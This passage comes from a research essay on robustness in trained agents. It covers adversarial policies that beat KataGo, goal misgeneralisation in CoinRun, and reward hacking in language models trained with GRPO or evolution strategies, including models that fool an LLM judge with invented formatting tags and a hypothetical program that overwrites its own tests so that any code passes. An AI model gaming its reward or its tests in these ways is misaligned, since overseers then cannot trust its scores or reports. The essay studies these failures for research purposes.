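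More noise makes this controller more brittle, because $d$ grows with $\sigma$. Doyle remarks that engineers had often regarded assuming stronger noise as a makeshift way to reduce sensitivity. Whether it helps depends on where the noise enters. With $q=1$, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to a million shrinks the upper margin in Doyle's example from 5.6 per cent to 0.02 per cent. But if the noise pushes only $x_2$, the quantity the command acts on, the same increase raises the margin from 8 per cent to about 500 per cent. Noise there resembles a command of the wrong strength, so the best filter relies less on its prediction of what the command did. Doyle suggests adding suitable fictitious noise during the design as a remedy.

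The rectangle learner drifted towards the square because the square was more tolerant of the learner's own cutting errors. In Doyle's system, the noise and the later disturbance have different effects, so maximising the average reward can make the system more tolerant of the noise but less tolerant of the disturbance.

### Varying the dynamics in training

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to randomise the dynamics. At the start of each attempt, the simulator draws a new mass, friction or motor strength from a chosen range, and the policy has to do well on average over the whole range. If $J(\pi,m)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $m$, the objective becomes

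$$\mathbb{E}_m\left[J(\pi,m)\right].$$

Doyle's system shows how much varying $m$ during training can change which controller is selected. With $q=\sigma=1$ and his original noise, the best controller for $m=1$ has an average cost of 401 and is stable for $m$ between about 0.92 and 1.06. If training draws $m$ uniformly from 0.9 to 1.1, this controller is unstable in about a third of the attempts, and its average cost grows without limit as the attempts get longer.

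Another controller uses the same feedback rule, but its filter corrects $x_1$ by 5 times the prediction error and $x_2$ by 7.5 times. It is stable for $m$ from about 0.86 to 1.16, so its average cost over the training range is finite. At $m=1$ its cost is 532, a third more than the best controller's. Although both receive the same kind of scalar score, a learner that trains only at $m=1$ should reject this controller, while one that trains on the randomised system should prefer it to the first controller.

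The protection covers only what the designer varied. At $m=1.2$, the second controller runs away too. In Lee and Yoon's robot experiments, training against an agent that pushed the robot protected it well against a heavier torso but less well against a slippery floor. The designer also has to choose a range wide enough to include the real dynamics, and a wider range may rule out the controllers that perform best under any particular dynamics.

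### Beating a superhuman Go program

Random variation in training may still miss a weakness that an opponent can find. KataGo, the strongest openly available program for the board game Go, learns mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, its neural network guides a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

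The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which loses under the computer rules KataGo trained on. When Wang and colleagues forbade such passes, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another attacker against the repaired program. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

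The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired program when the program played without search. It won 95.7 per cent when the program used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the original program, it won 72 per cent of 50 games even at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

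KataGo beats professionals but loses to the attacker, a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat. Average strength is therefore a bad guide to how a program fares against a particular opponent. In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures its ring of stones.

People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

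### Defences and new attackers

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against that network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued and expanded. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds, with 18 per cent of the defender's practice games against the latest attacker. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision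 transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then tested each defended program against attackers trained against it.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
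| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five attackers captured rings, which differed in size and in the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick, which they call the gift attack, where KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

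The defences partly worked. The separately trained attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, more search also cut the 65 per cent in the table to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. Training against a known attack took little computation and worked well. But each defence left related attacks open, and finding one often took a small fraction of the computation used to train the defender.

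A hybrid of the two network types may help. The hybrid in *ResTNet* (2024) reduced the original ring attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. That test used the known attacker, so it doesn't show how the hybrid would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

The newest network in Tseng and colleagues' experiments dates from May 2024, and no one appears to have published tests of later networks against newly trained attackers. KataGo has kept training since then, and in April 2026 the project began using a new large network from outside contributors for self-play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting, so the match is evidence about KataGo's strength in ordinary play but doesn't establish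 whether the ring attack still works.

### Random noise and the worst noise

Attacks also expose weaknesses in simulated robots that have learned to walk. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared PPO agents trained normally with agents trained against an adversary that altered their observations, within a small range, to minimize their reward. They then tested both kinds of agent with uniform random noise and five attacks. The table gives average returns, including for a third method, BARPO, which uses a weaker adversary. "Worst" is the lowest return under any of the six disturbances.

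| Robot | Ordinary: undisturbed / random / worst | Adversarial: undisturbed / worst | BARPO: undisturbed / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 2,923 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 4,628 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / 4,463 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / 5,329 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

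Random noise reduced the ordinary agents' return by between 1 and 12 per cent, while the worst attack within the same range reduced it by nearly 100 per cent or more. A test that used only random noise would have made these agents look robust.

A rough calculation shows how much more an adversary can disturb an agent than random sensor noise with the same bound. Suppose the agent's action depends equally on $n$ sensor readings, and each reading can be off by up to $\epsilon$. Independent uniform errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of $\epsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. An adversary can push every reading in the harmful direction, for a total of $n\epsilon$. This is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{3n}$, or about 7 for 17 readings. An adversary can also keep pushing in the same direction over many steps, while random errors keep changing sign.

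Adversarial training made the agents much more robust to harmful errors, but it reduced their undisturbed return by 32 to 72 per cent. Even under random noise, the ordinary agents earned higher returns on all four robots. An adversarially trained agent is therefore the better choice only if the errors it faces are likely to be selected for harm rather than random.

Li and colleagues argue that the same policy can be best both with and without an adversary, if the adversary may make only changes that leave the best action the same. They attribute the loss in reward to the difficulty of finding that policy. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the reward of fragile policies but hardly changes that of robust ones. This creates deep valleys in the reward surface, so a learner that moves uphill in small steps can get stuck on a peak where the policy is robust but earns little reward. In a small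 example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at such a peak.

The small example shows that this can happen, and the results with a weaker adversary suggest that it also happens in the robots. BARPO's adversary tries to change the agent's behaviour as much as possible instead of directly minimising its reward. Li and colleagues also tested BARPO without the ordinary training that the full method mixes in. Compared with adversarial training, this version raised undisturbed returns by 75 to 156 per cent and raised worst-case returns on every robot, by 4 to 209 per cent. Both could not have risen if the adversarially trained agents had already made the best possible trade-off between the two. However, the worst-case returns cover only the six disturbances that the researchers tried, and KataGo's history shows that a new attacker can change such a figure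 greatly.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also break when nothing interferes with its observations or movements. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with new levels. A program can generate any number of levels, but it always puts the coin at the far right.

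In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the rewarded one. It differs from reward hacking because the reward is correct and the agent scores badly on it.

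During training, an agent earned the same reward whether its goal was to go right or to get the coin. This held even when the agent slipped, because the coin was still at the far right. The argument that training favors noise-tolerant solutions therefore gives no reason to expect one goal over the other.

Counting coins alone can hide the failure, because an agent moving right often runs into the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training collected 59 per cent of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. When the trained agent missed a coin, it kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested what their agent was pursuing by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right.

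Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins throughout the level.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. Going to a location that is usually right can earn nearly as much reward as searching for the cheese, and it may be easier to learn.

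In another maze, the agent was always rewarded for reaching a yellow line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward had given it no basis for preferring colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the learning method or the images.

### Would more variety be enough?

A natural reply is that all these agents lacked variety in training, and that the scalar form of the reward was not to blame. A short calculation supports the first half. Suppose a situation makes up a share $p$ of training, and handling it badly costs the agent $\Delta$ in reward. Fixing the fault then raises the average reward by only

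$$p\,\Delta .$$

$p$ was zero for a command of the wrong strength in Doyle's problem and for a coin in the middle of a level, so what a policy did in those cases had no effect on its average reward.

The reply holds completely for Doyle's controller. Engineers can calculate that controller from the full equations of the system without learning it from scores, so richer feedback about the same system would have led to the same controller. Varying $m$ changes which controller is chosen, even if the learner sees only its cost.

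The reply also explains CoinRun well, since placing a few coins at random changed what the agent learned while the reward stayed the same. But the scalar reward did contribute to the problem, because the agent could learn from it that it had succeeded, but not whether the coin or the wall was the reason. A signal that pointed to the coin could have settled this without new levels. Richer feedback doesn't always prevent such failures, though. Langosco and colleagues note that networks trained on labelled examples also learn shortcuts that fail in new conditions.

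In Go, the scalar form of the reward is unlikely to be the cause. KataGo trains on more than wins and losses, since its network also learns to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board, yet it still failed to detect the danger to its rings. The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional network is an unlikely cause too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

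KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about other large groups of stones doesn't carry over well enough. There are also far too many kinds of ring fight to practise each one, since rings differ in size, the stones inside them and the groups around them. An attacker needs only one kind that the network misjudges, because it can steer every game towards that position, which raises $p$ from almost zero to one.

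Lack of variety may thus explain the failures in Go, but this explanation has not yet led to a practical fix. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues recommend training against a population of opponents and finding ways to generate attacks with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a broader training method that chooses the environment and the opponent together. None of this work has yet produced a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

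In the robot experiments, adversarial training exposed the agents to the disturbances that ordinary training lacked. This made them more robust but much worse at walking. Training conditions have to be varied enough to include the harmful cases while still letting the agent learn good solutions.

Designers also have to know what to vary. Motor strength and coin position are easy to list once someone has thought of them, but other weaknesses can be hard to foresee. Although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts had studied with it, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weakness involving rings of stones before their attacker did.

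## Do language models trained on outcome rewards learn robust solutions or fragile shortcuts?

The CoinRun agents learned to run right because running right had always led to the coin. A language model can learn a shortcut in the same way if its only feedback is a score for its final answer. Many different texts get the same score, including some that don't solve the problem.

### Noise in the choice of words

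A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), drawing each from a probability distribution. To train it on outcomes, a program compares its final answer with the correct one and gives 1 or 0. With GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each answer $i$ receives the credit

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R},$$

where $R_i$ is its score and $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of six answers are right, each right answer gets +1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so a lucky guess at the end of a muddled argument also reinforces the muddle. If all six answers are right, or all six are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

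The noise in a language model's output comes from sampling tokens. A designer can remove it by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding). Training can also reduce it by making the most likely tokens even more likely. This is exploration noise, and a language model has no equivalent of the hand tremor that remains after a person practises.

Suppose a solution contains 100 tokens where a wrong choice ruins the answer, and the model chooses wrongly 0.5 per cent of the time. It succeeds 61 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to 78 per cent, and so does checking the work and catching half the errors. The two improvements earn the same reward, although checking might also help when a tool returns a wrong number, and making fewer errors in choosing tokens would not.

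*Flat-RLVR* provides some evidence that ordinary training makes a model's word choice steadier but loses some solutions the model could previously find. Before training, a small model solved 42.3 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt and 91.5 per cent within 256 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 56.7 per cent at the first attempt but only 85.6 per cent within 256. With the addition of SAM, the training step that looks for flat regions, it solved 54.5 per cent at the first attempt and 89.6 per cent within 256.

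They also measured sharpness in a maths model. Small random changes to the parameters raised the training loss by 0.443 on average after ordinary GRPO and by 0.060 after GRPO with SAM. As with PPO's simulated robots, reward alone had not led the model to the flattest region available. However, this loss depends on the probabilities of a fixed set of sampled answers, so it doesn't show how many more questions a perturbed model would get wrong.

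### Evolution strategies for large models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to eight billion parameters using evolution strategies, which average reward over many copies of a model with slightly perturbed parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, they argue that this method should favour honest solutions if robust solutions still score well after small parameter changes and reward hacks do not. They expect a hack to score well at few nearby parameter settings, which would lower its average reward.

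At each step, their program made 30 copies of the model and added Gaussian noise to every parameter of each copy. The copies answered the training questions with greedy decoding, so differences in score came only from the parameters. The program then updated the parameters by

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30}Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$ before scaling by $\sigma$, $Z_n$ is that copy's score in standard deviations above or below the average, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method needs no gradients, which saves a lot of memory.

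The main test was Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies beat both PPO and GRPO on all seven models. They raised the accuracy of the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while GRPO raised it to at most 0.5 per cent.

Later comparisons found a smaller advantage for evolution strategies, or none. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO did better in seven of their eight comparisons. The table shows percentage accuracy on Countdown, using the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO settings.

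| Study | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.1 | 74.5 |

GRPO's accuracy on the same Qwen2.5 model ranges from 14.8 to 56.4 per cent, a wider spread than any difference between the methods. Much of the original advantage over GRPO may therefore come from a weak baseline.

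Accuracy is weak evidence of robustness, but Qiu and colleagues also predicted that models trained with evolution strategies would be less likely to break during later training. The evidence so far is against this prediction. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and then on three other tasks. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5 to 64.9 per cent on average, although the runs varied widely. With GRPO, it rose from 69.2 to 70.5 per cent. In a single run with a Llama model, accuracy fell from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent with evolution strategies and rose from 37.8 to 40.3 per cent with GRPO.

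Abdi and colleagues found that a model can lose other abilities even while training on a single task. Their model stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 steps of evolution strategies, but its accuracy on a test of everyday common sense kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. When they trained with GRPO instead, accuracy on that test stayed stable.

These results don't prove that the solutions are brittle. Hoy and colleagues trained each solution further with the method that had produced it, and evolution strategies moved the parameters about 90 times as far. The solutions may tolerate small parameter changes but fail after such large ones. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cautions that researchers have not shown that the distance parameters move generally predicts forgetting, let alone causes it.

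### Short answers and nonsense

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods' tendency to hack by training a seven-billion-parameter model to answer briefly. The reward depended only on length:

$$R=-\left|\operatorname{len}(y)-\operatorname{len}(s)\right|,$$

where $y$ is the model's answer and $s$ is the shortest correct answer. When asked for a primary colour, the model could earn the maximum with "Red" or with any three symbols.

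Some GRPO models learned to write short strings of nonsense. Qiu and colleagues prevented this with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. GRPO models sometimes hacked the reward when the penalty's weight was 0 or 0.01, but not at 0.0167 or above. Models trained with evolution strategies had no such penalty and never hacked the reward in these experiments. With the larger of two noise settings, they reached an average rescaled reward of 0.919, about the same as GRPO's best of 0.911, and their word probabilities changed roughly half as much.

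This is encouraging, but each setting had only four runs, and finding no hacks in eight runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31 per cent. The smaller change in word probabilities may also not carry over to other tasks. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on maths after Countdown, evolution strategies changed its answers to chemistry questions far more than GRPO did (median KL divergence of 0.31 compared with 0.01).

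The result also has explanations other than flatness. No fixed string has the right length for every question. If half the correct answers have three characters and half have seven, a model that always writes five characters loses two points per question, while a model that answers correctly loses none. The honest solution may therefore have earned more reward even without noise.

Qiu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the perturbed copies avoided the hack because they explored less. GRPO draws every token at random, which gives it many chances to try a nonsensical symbol and be rewarded for it. The perturbed copies always write their most likely token, so they may never have tried the hack. If so, their success isn't evidence about whether the hack was narrow.

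A direct test would add the same noise to the parameters of a hacked model and an honest one with equal reward, then compare how much reward each loses. Qiu and colleagues did not report such a test, and they call their account of how noise smooths the reward a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

### Do the two methods climb the same slope?

Readers who discussed the paper online objected that evolution strategies estimate the gradient of expected reward, as policy gradient methods do. If the perturbations are small, the two methods should follow nearly the same gradient and find the same reward hacks.

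The perturbations here were probably too large for that. Their standard deviation was 0.001 or 0.0015, at least as large as in the Sudoku experiment by Dailey and colleagues, where curvature affected the scores.

Under greedy decoding, a very small change in the parameters usually leaves every most likely token the same, so the model's score stays constant and then jumps, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. GRPO and evolution strategies learn from the same scores, but GRPO gets a nonzero gradient by averaging the reward over randomly sampled tokens, while evolution strategies get one by averaging it over parameters.

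Evolution strategies and GRPO may still find closely related solutions. Hoy and colleagues mixed the parameters of a model trained with each method in different proportions, and the mixtures did about as well as the originals, sometimes better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution strategies reach a broad region while GRPO reaches a separate, narrow peak. However, the tasks had no known hack, so solutions that exploit the reward could be far from solutions that don't.

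Hoy and colleagues also moved the original model's parameters in the direction each training method had taken. Accuracy rose quickly along GRPO's direction and soon fell once the model went past the trained solution. Accuracy changed more slowly along the direction taken by evolution strategies. But most of that direction is a random walk through parameters that hardly affect the task, so the slower change doesn't show that the solution tolerates errors in the parameters that matter.

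The averaging in evolution strategies penalises a hack for being narrow, but a high enough score can outweigh the penalty. Suppose 999 of 1,000 copies score 1 and one copy finds a hack that scores 100. That copy is then 31.6 standard deviations above the average. With a step size of half the noise, as in these experiments, a single update moves the model 1.6 per cent of the way towards it. When scores can only be 0 or 1, no hack can score high enough to outweigh the penalty.

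### Penalising steep rewards

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tries to avoid hacks while keeping policy gradient. It subtracts a penalty for steepness from the measured reward $\tilde R$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]-\gamma\left\|\nabla J\right\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected measured reward and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. The program estimates the effect of the penalty by computing the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once slightly further along the slope. This adds little time, because writing the answers takes far longer than updating the model. In one maths experiment, the answers took 7.4 seconds per step and the update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06.

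The argument links steepness to errors in a reward model, which is a network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Call two answers a sharp pair if they are within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their measured rewards differ by more than $K$. Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$. The reward model must then exaggerate the difference between the answers in every sharp pair. If $P$ is the share of pairs that are sharp, its prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

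$$2\left[s(K)-s(L\delta)\right]^2P,\qquad s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and one sharp pair in ten, the excess is at least 0.013. The rest of the argument is that a policy at a flat maximum rarely produces sharp pairs. This step adapts Lee and Yoon's proposition and shares its weakness, since the proposition gives only an upper limit on how far the actions can shift safely.

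The proof's assumptions fit language models poorly. It uses continuous actions with bell-curve noise and needs a distance between answers. The researchers suggest measuring how close two answers are in meaning, but two almost identical solutions to a maths problem can differ in one digit that makes one right and the other wrong. They also acknowledge that the penalty might favour a flat but incorrect maximum and could cause hacking there, though they did not see this happen.

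The penalty also treats exact solutions differently from averaging over noise. For the rectangle learner, it is proportional to

$$\left\|\nabla r\right\|^2=4(ab-1)^2(a^2+b^2).$$

The gradient penalty is zero for every rectangle with the right area, so it can't move a learner from the strip to the square once the area is exact. If the area is off by 0.1, the penalty is about eight times as large near the strip as near the square. A gradient penalty therefore favours tolerant solutions only while the learner is still making errors. In language models, each gradient comes from a limited batch of answers, so some error remains.

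The clearest experiment used grade-school maths problems. In one version, a program checked whether the answer was right. In another, a second language model, which was given the right answer, scored the solution from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems answered correctly after training with no penalty, a KL penalty or a gradient penalty.

| Parameters in trained model | Who scored the answers | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
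|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Program | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 billion | Judge | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion | Program | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 1.5 billion | Judge | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a gradient penalty, the trained models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent before training to 1.9 per cent, although the same method had reached 72.9 per cent with a reliable checking program. The penalty prevented most of this damage. Even with the penalty, the smaller model was 15 percentage points less accurate with the judge than with the program.

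The penalty also helped when the reward model was trained on preferences between answers to general instructions. With it, a three-billion-parameter model won 59.2 per cent of comparisons against reference answers, compared with 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with no penalty. The advantage was smaller for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

Another pattern appeared on a harder set of maths problems. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent on the hardest questions between steps 250 and 1,000, but rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest. With the penalty, both rose. The score was accurate throughout, so the pattern without the penalty is better described as neglect of hard questions than as a kind of reward hacking, which is what the researchers call it.

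These results show that the penalty helps, but they don't establish that hacks are sharp. The gradient grew larger as hacking began, which fits the theory, but a gradient is also large when a model has found any quick way to raise its score. In their summarisation experiment, for example, the researchers periodically reset the KL penalty so that it pulled towards the current model instead of the original. After each reset, the gradient jumped while the reward climbed quickly. Later, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's errors all fell, but changes that happen together during training can't show which one caused the others.

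### A parallel test with images

Image generators provide a related test, because a high-scoring picture can look worse to people. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026), Kim and Sim trained these generators to produce pictures that a reward model scores highly. They measured sharpness as how much a picture's score fell after a small change chosen to lower it.

During one generator's training, higher sharpness correlated with lower scores from two reward models that weren't used to train it (−0.80 and −0.67). Sharpness and the scores may simply both have changed as training went on, so the correlations don't show that sharpness caused the decline.

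Kim and Sim then computed each update after making the worst small change to the picture and to the generator's parameters. With a training method called AlignProp, this raised one independent score from 20.21 to 21.53 and the other from 0.032 to 0.528. In a small study, 17 people preferred the new pictures in 57 to 68 per cent of comparisons, depending on the generator and method.

The score used for training also rose from 24.93 to 32.02. If the method had worked only by keeping the generator off high but narrow peaks, that score should have stayed the same or fallen. The method seems to have made training more effective in general, as SAM did for the simulated robots.

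These generators also received more than a scalar reward. The training method computed how the score would change with every pixel, which gave the direction to change the picture in to raise the score. Training with that information can find tiny changes that exploit a reward model much more easily than training with the score alone. Sharp hacks may therefore be more common in image training than in language models trained on outcomes.

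### A hack that always works

A flat reward doesn't rule out a hack. Suppose the gauge in the rectangle task is broken and reads an area of exactly 1 whenever side $a$ is longer than 3. If cutting errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a learner that aims for $a=4$ is ten standard deviations inside the faulty range. Its expected loss is practically zero for any $b$, compared with 0.0201 for the square, the best genuine solution, so averaging over noise favours the hack. The measured reward is also flat in every direction there, so neither SAM nor a gradient penalty would push the learner out.

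If the gauge fails only when $a$ is between 2.99 and 3.01, the same cutting errors take the learner outside this range 92 per cent of the time, so averaging removes most of the hack's benefit. But if the learner reduces its errors to 0.003, the hack works 99.9 per cent of the time.

Smoothing thus selects for a reliably high score, whether or not the score measures the intended goal. It can discourage a string of symbols that fools a judge only when every symbol is right. But it would favour a program that overwrites its own tests so that any code passes, because almost no error elsewhere in the code could lower the score. A learner still has to find such a hack, and a learner that starts at the square gets no signal that the gauge fails at $a=3$. Limited exploration can protect the learner from the hack for a while, but this protection doesn't come from flatness.

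### When the problem changes

A model can also earn its reward without exploiting flaws in the scoring, but rely on features of the training problems that later change. To find out whether outcome rewards make this more likely, researchers could train one copy of a model on final-answer scores and another on worked solutions, then test both on reworded problems. No one appears to have published this exact comparison.

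*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes two ways of training the same base models on the same 47,000 maths problems. One uses GRPO to reward correct final answers, and the other trains the model to imitate correct solutions written by a stronger model. The resulting pairs would be suitable for testing on reworded problems because both models in a pair share a base model and training problems, though the imitating model would still benefit from the stronger model's reasoning.

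The wording of the test problems matters too. GSM-Symbolic, a widely used set of altered problems, changes names, numbers and intermediate steps. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) points out that changing several things at once makes it hard to tell which change caused a mistake. It instead rewords problems while keeping the numbers, logic and answer the same, much as a teacher might vary an exam question.

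Simple changes to a problem don't necessarily cause a large drop in accuracy. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a thousand GSM-Symbolic problems in their original and altered forms. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the altered problems. Having it write and run code did not make it more robust. These are grade-school problems. The study also tested a finished commercial model, so the result can't separate the effects of outcome rewards from those of the rest of its training.

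*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) tested a base model, the same model after training on worked solutions, and that second model after further training on rewards. Both kinds of training made some competition problems solvable and others unsolvable. The reward-trained model could solve no more problems than the one trained only on worked solutions. This is consistent with the loss of alternative solutions in *Flat-RLVR*, but the study measured which problems a model can solve at all, which is only weak evidence of how well it handles new wording.

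*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports a shortcut similar to the one in CoinRun. A model trained first on worked examples and then with rewards, mostly on maths, answered only 43.8 per cent of other kinds of questions correctly, compared with 52.5 and 50.9 per cent for two other models. It had developed a habit of answering with numbers, which does no harm when every correct answer is a number, but it did this even when the question had nothing to do with maths.

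Prompting the model not to give arbitrary numbers raised its accuracy to 49.8 per cent. The model had kept most of its ability to answer these questions, and the drop came largely from how it presented its answers. The researchers suggest training on more varied questions, so that the habit would reduce the model's reward, or adding a small KL penalty.

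## Where does the comparison between people and gradient-based training hold, and where does it fail?

Practised throwers moved towards tolerant throws, while trained agents did so only under some conditions. The human results can predict what agents will do only if people and agents are alike in whatever produces the tolerance. That could be the noise in their actions, the way they explore, the feedback they get, the consequences of failing or the skills they start with.

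### Noise the learner cannot see

A policy-gradient program records every action it samples, so it can compute exactly how far each one was from the intended action. A person knows only part of that difference. Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian, in *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance*, estimated how large that part is. People reached for a target without seeing their arm and learned only whether they had hit it. They had to shift their reach by 15 degrees, and during the shift the experiment rewarded reaches that went further in the right direction than the average of their last ten.

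Twelve patients with cerebellar damage, which makes movements less steady, earned a reward on 57 per cent of reaches, compared with 73 per cent for healthy people of the same age and 76 per cent for young adults. Therrien and colleagues then fitted their reaching model, which splits the variation in each person's reaches into exploration that the person can learn from and motor noise that they can't. The table shows the standard deviations for one typical person from each group, and the share of the variance that was exploration.

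| Person | Motor noise | Exploration | Share that is exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 4.0° | 1.6° | 13% |
| Healthy older adult | 2.8° | 1.2° | 17% |
| Young adult | 0.4° | 3.4° | 99% |

The estimates for individuals are imprecise. The young adult's motor noise could be as high as 1.7 degrees, which would lower the last figure to about 79 per cent. As a group, the patients explored about as much as healthy people their age but had more motor noise.

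The model shows why this slows learning. If a reach earns a reward whenever it goes beyond the current aim, the aim moves on each trial by an average of

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{2\pi\,(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_m^2)}},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the exploration and $\sigma_m$ the motor noise. For the patient in the table this is 0.23 degrees. Without the motor noise it would be 0.63 degrees.

*Increasing Motor Noise Impairs Reinforcement Learning in Healthy Individuals* (Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian, 2018) tested this by adding noise. Eleven healthy people did a similar task, but the computer shifted each reach by a random angle before judging it. Without added noise, people learned about 12 of the 15 degrees. They learned about 10 degrees when the noise made their reaches 1.5 times as scattered, and about 5 when it made them 2.5 times as scattered.

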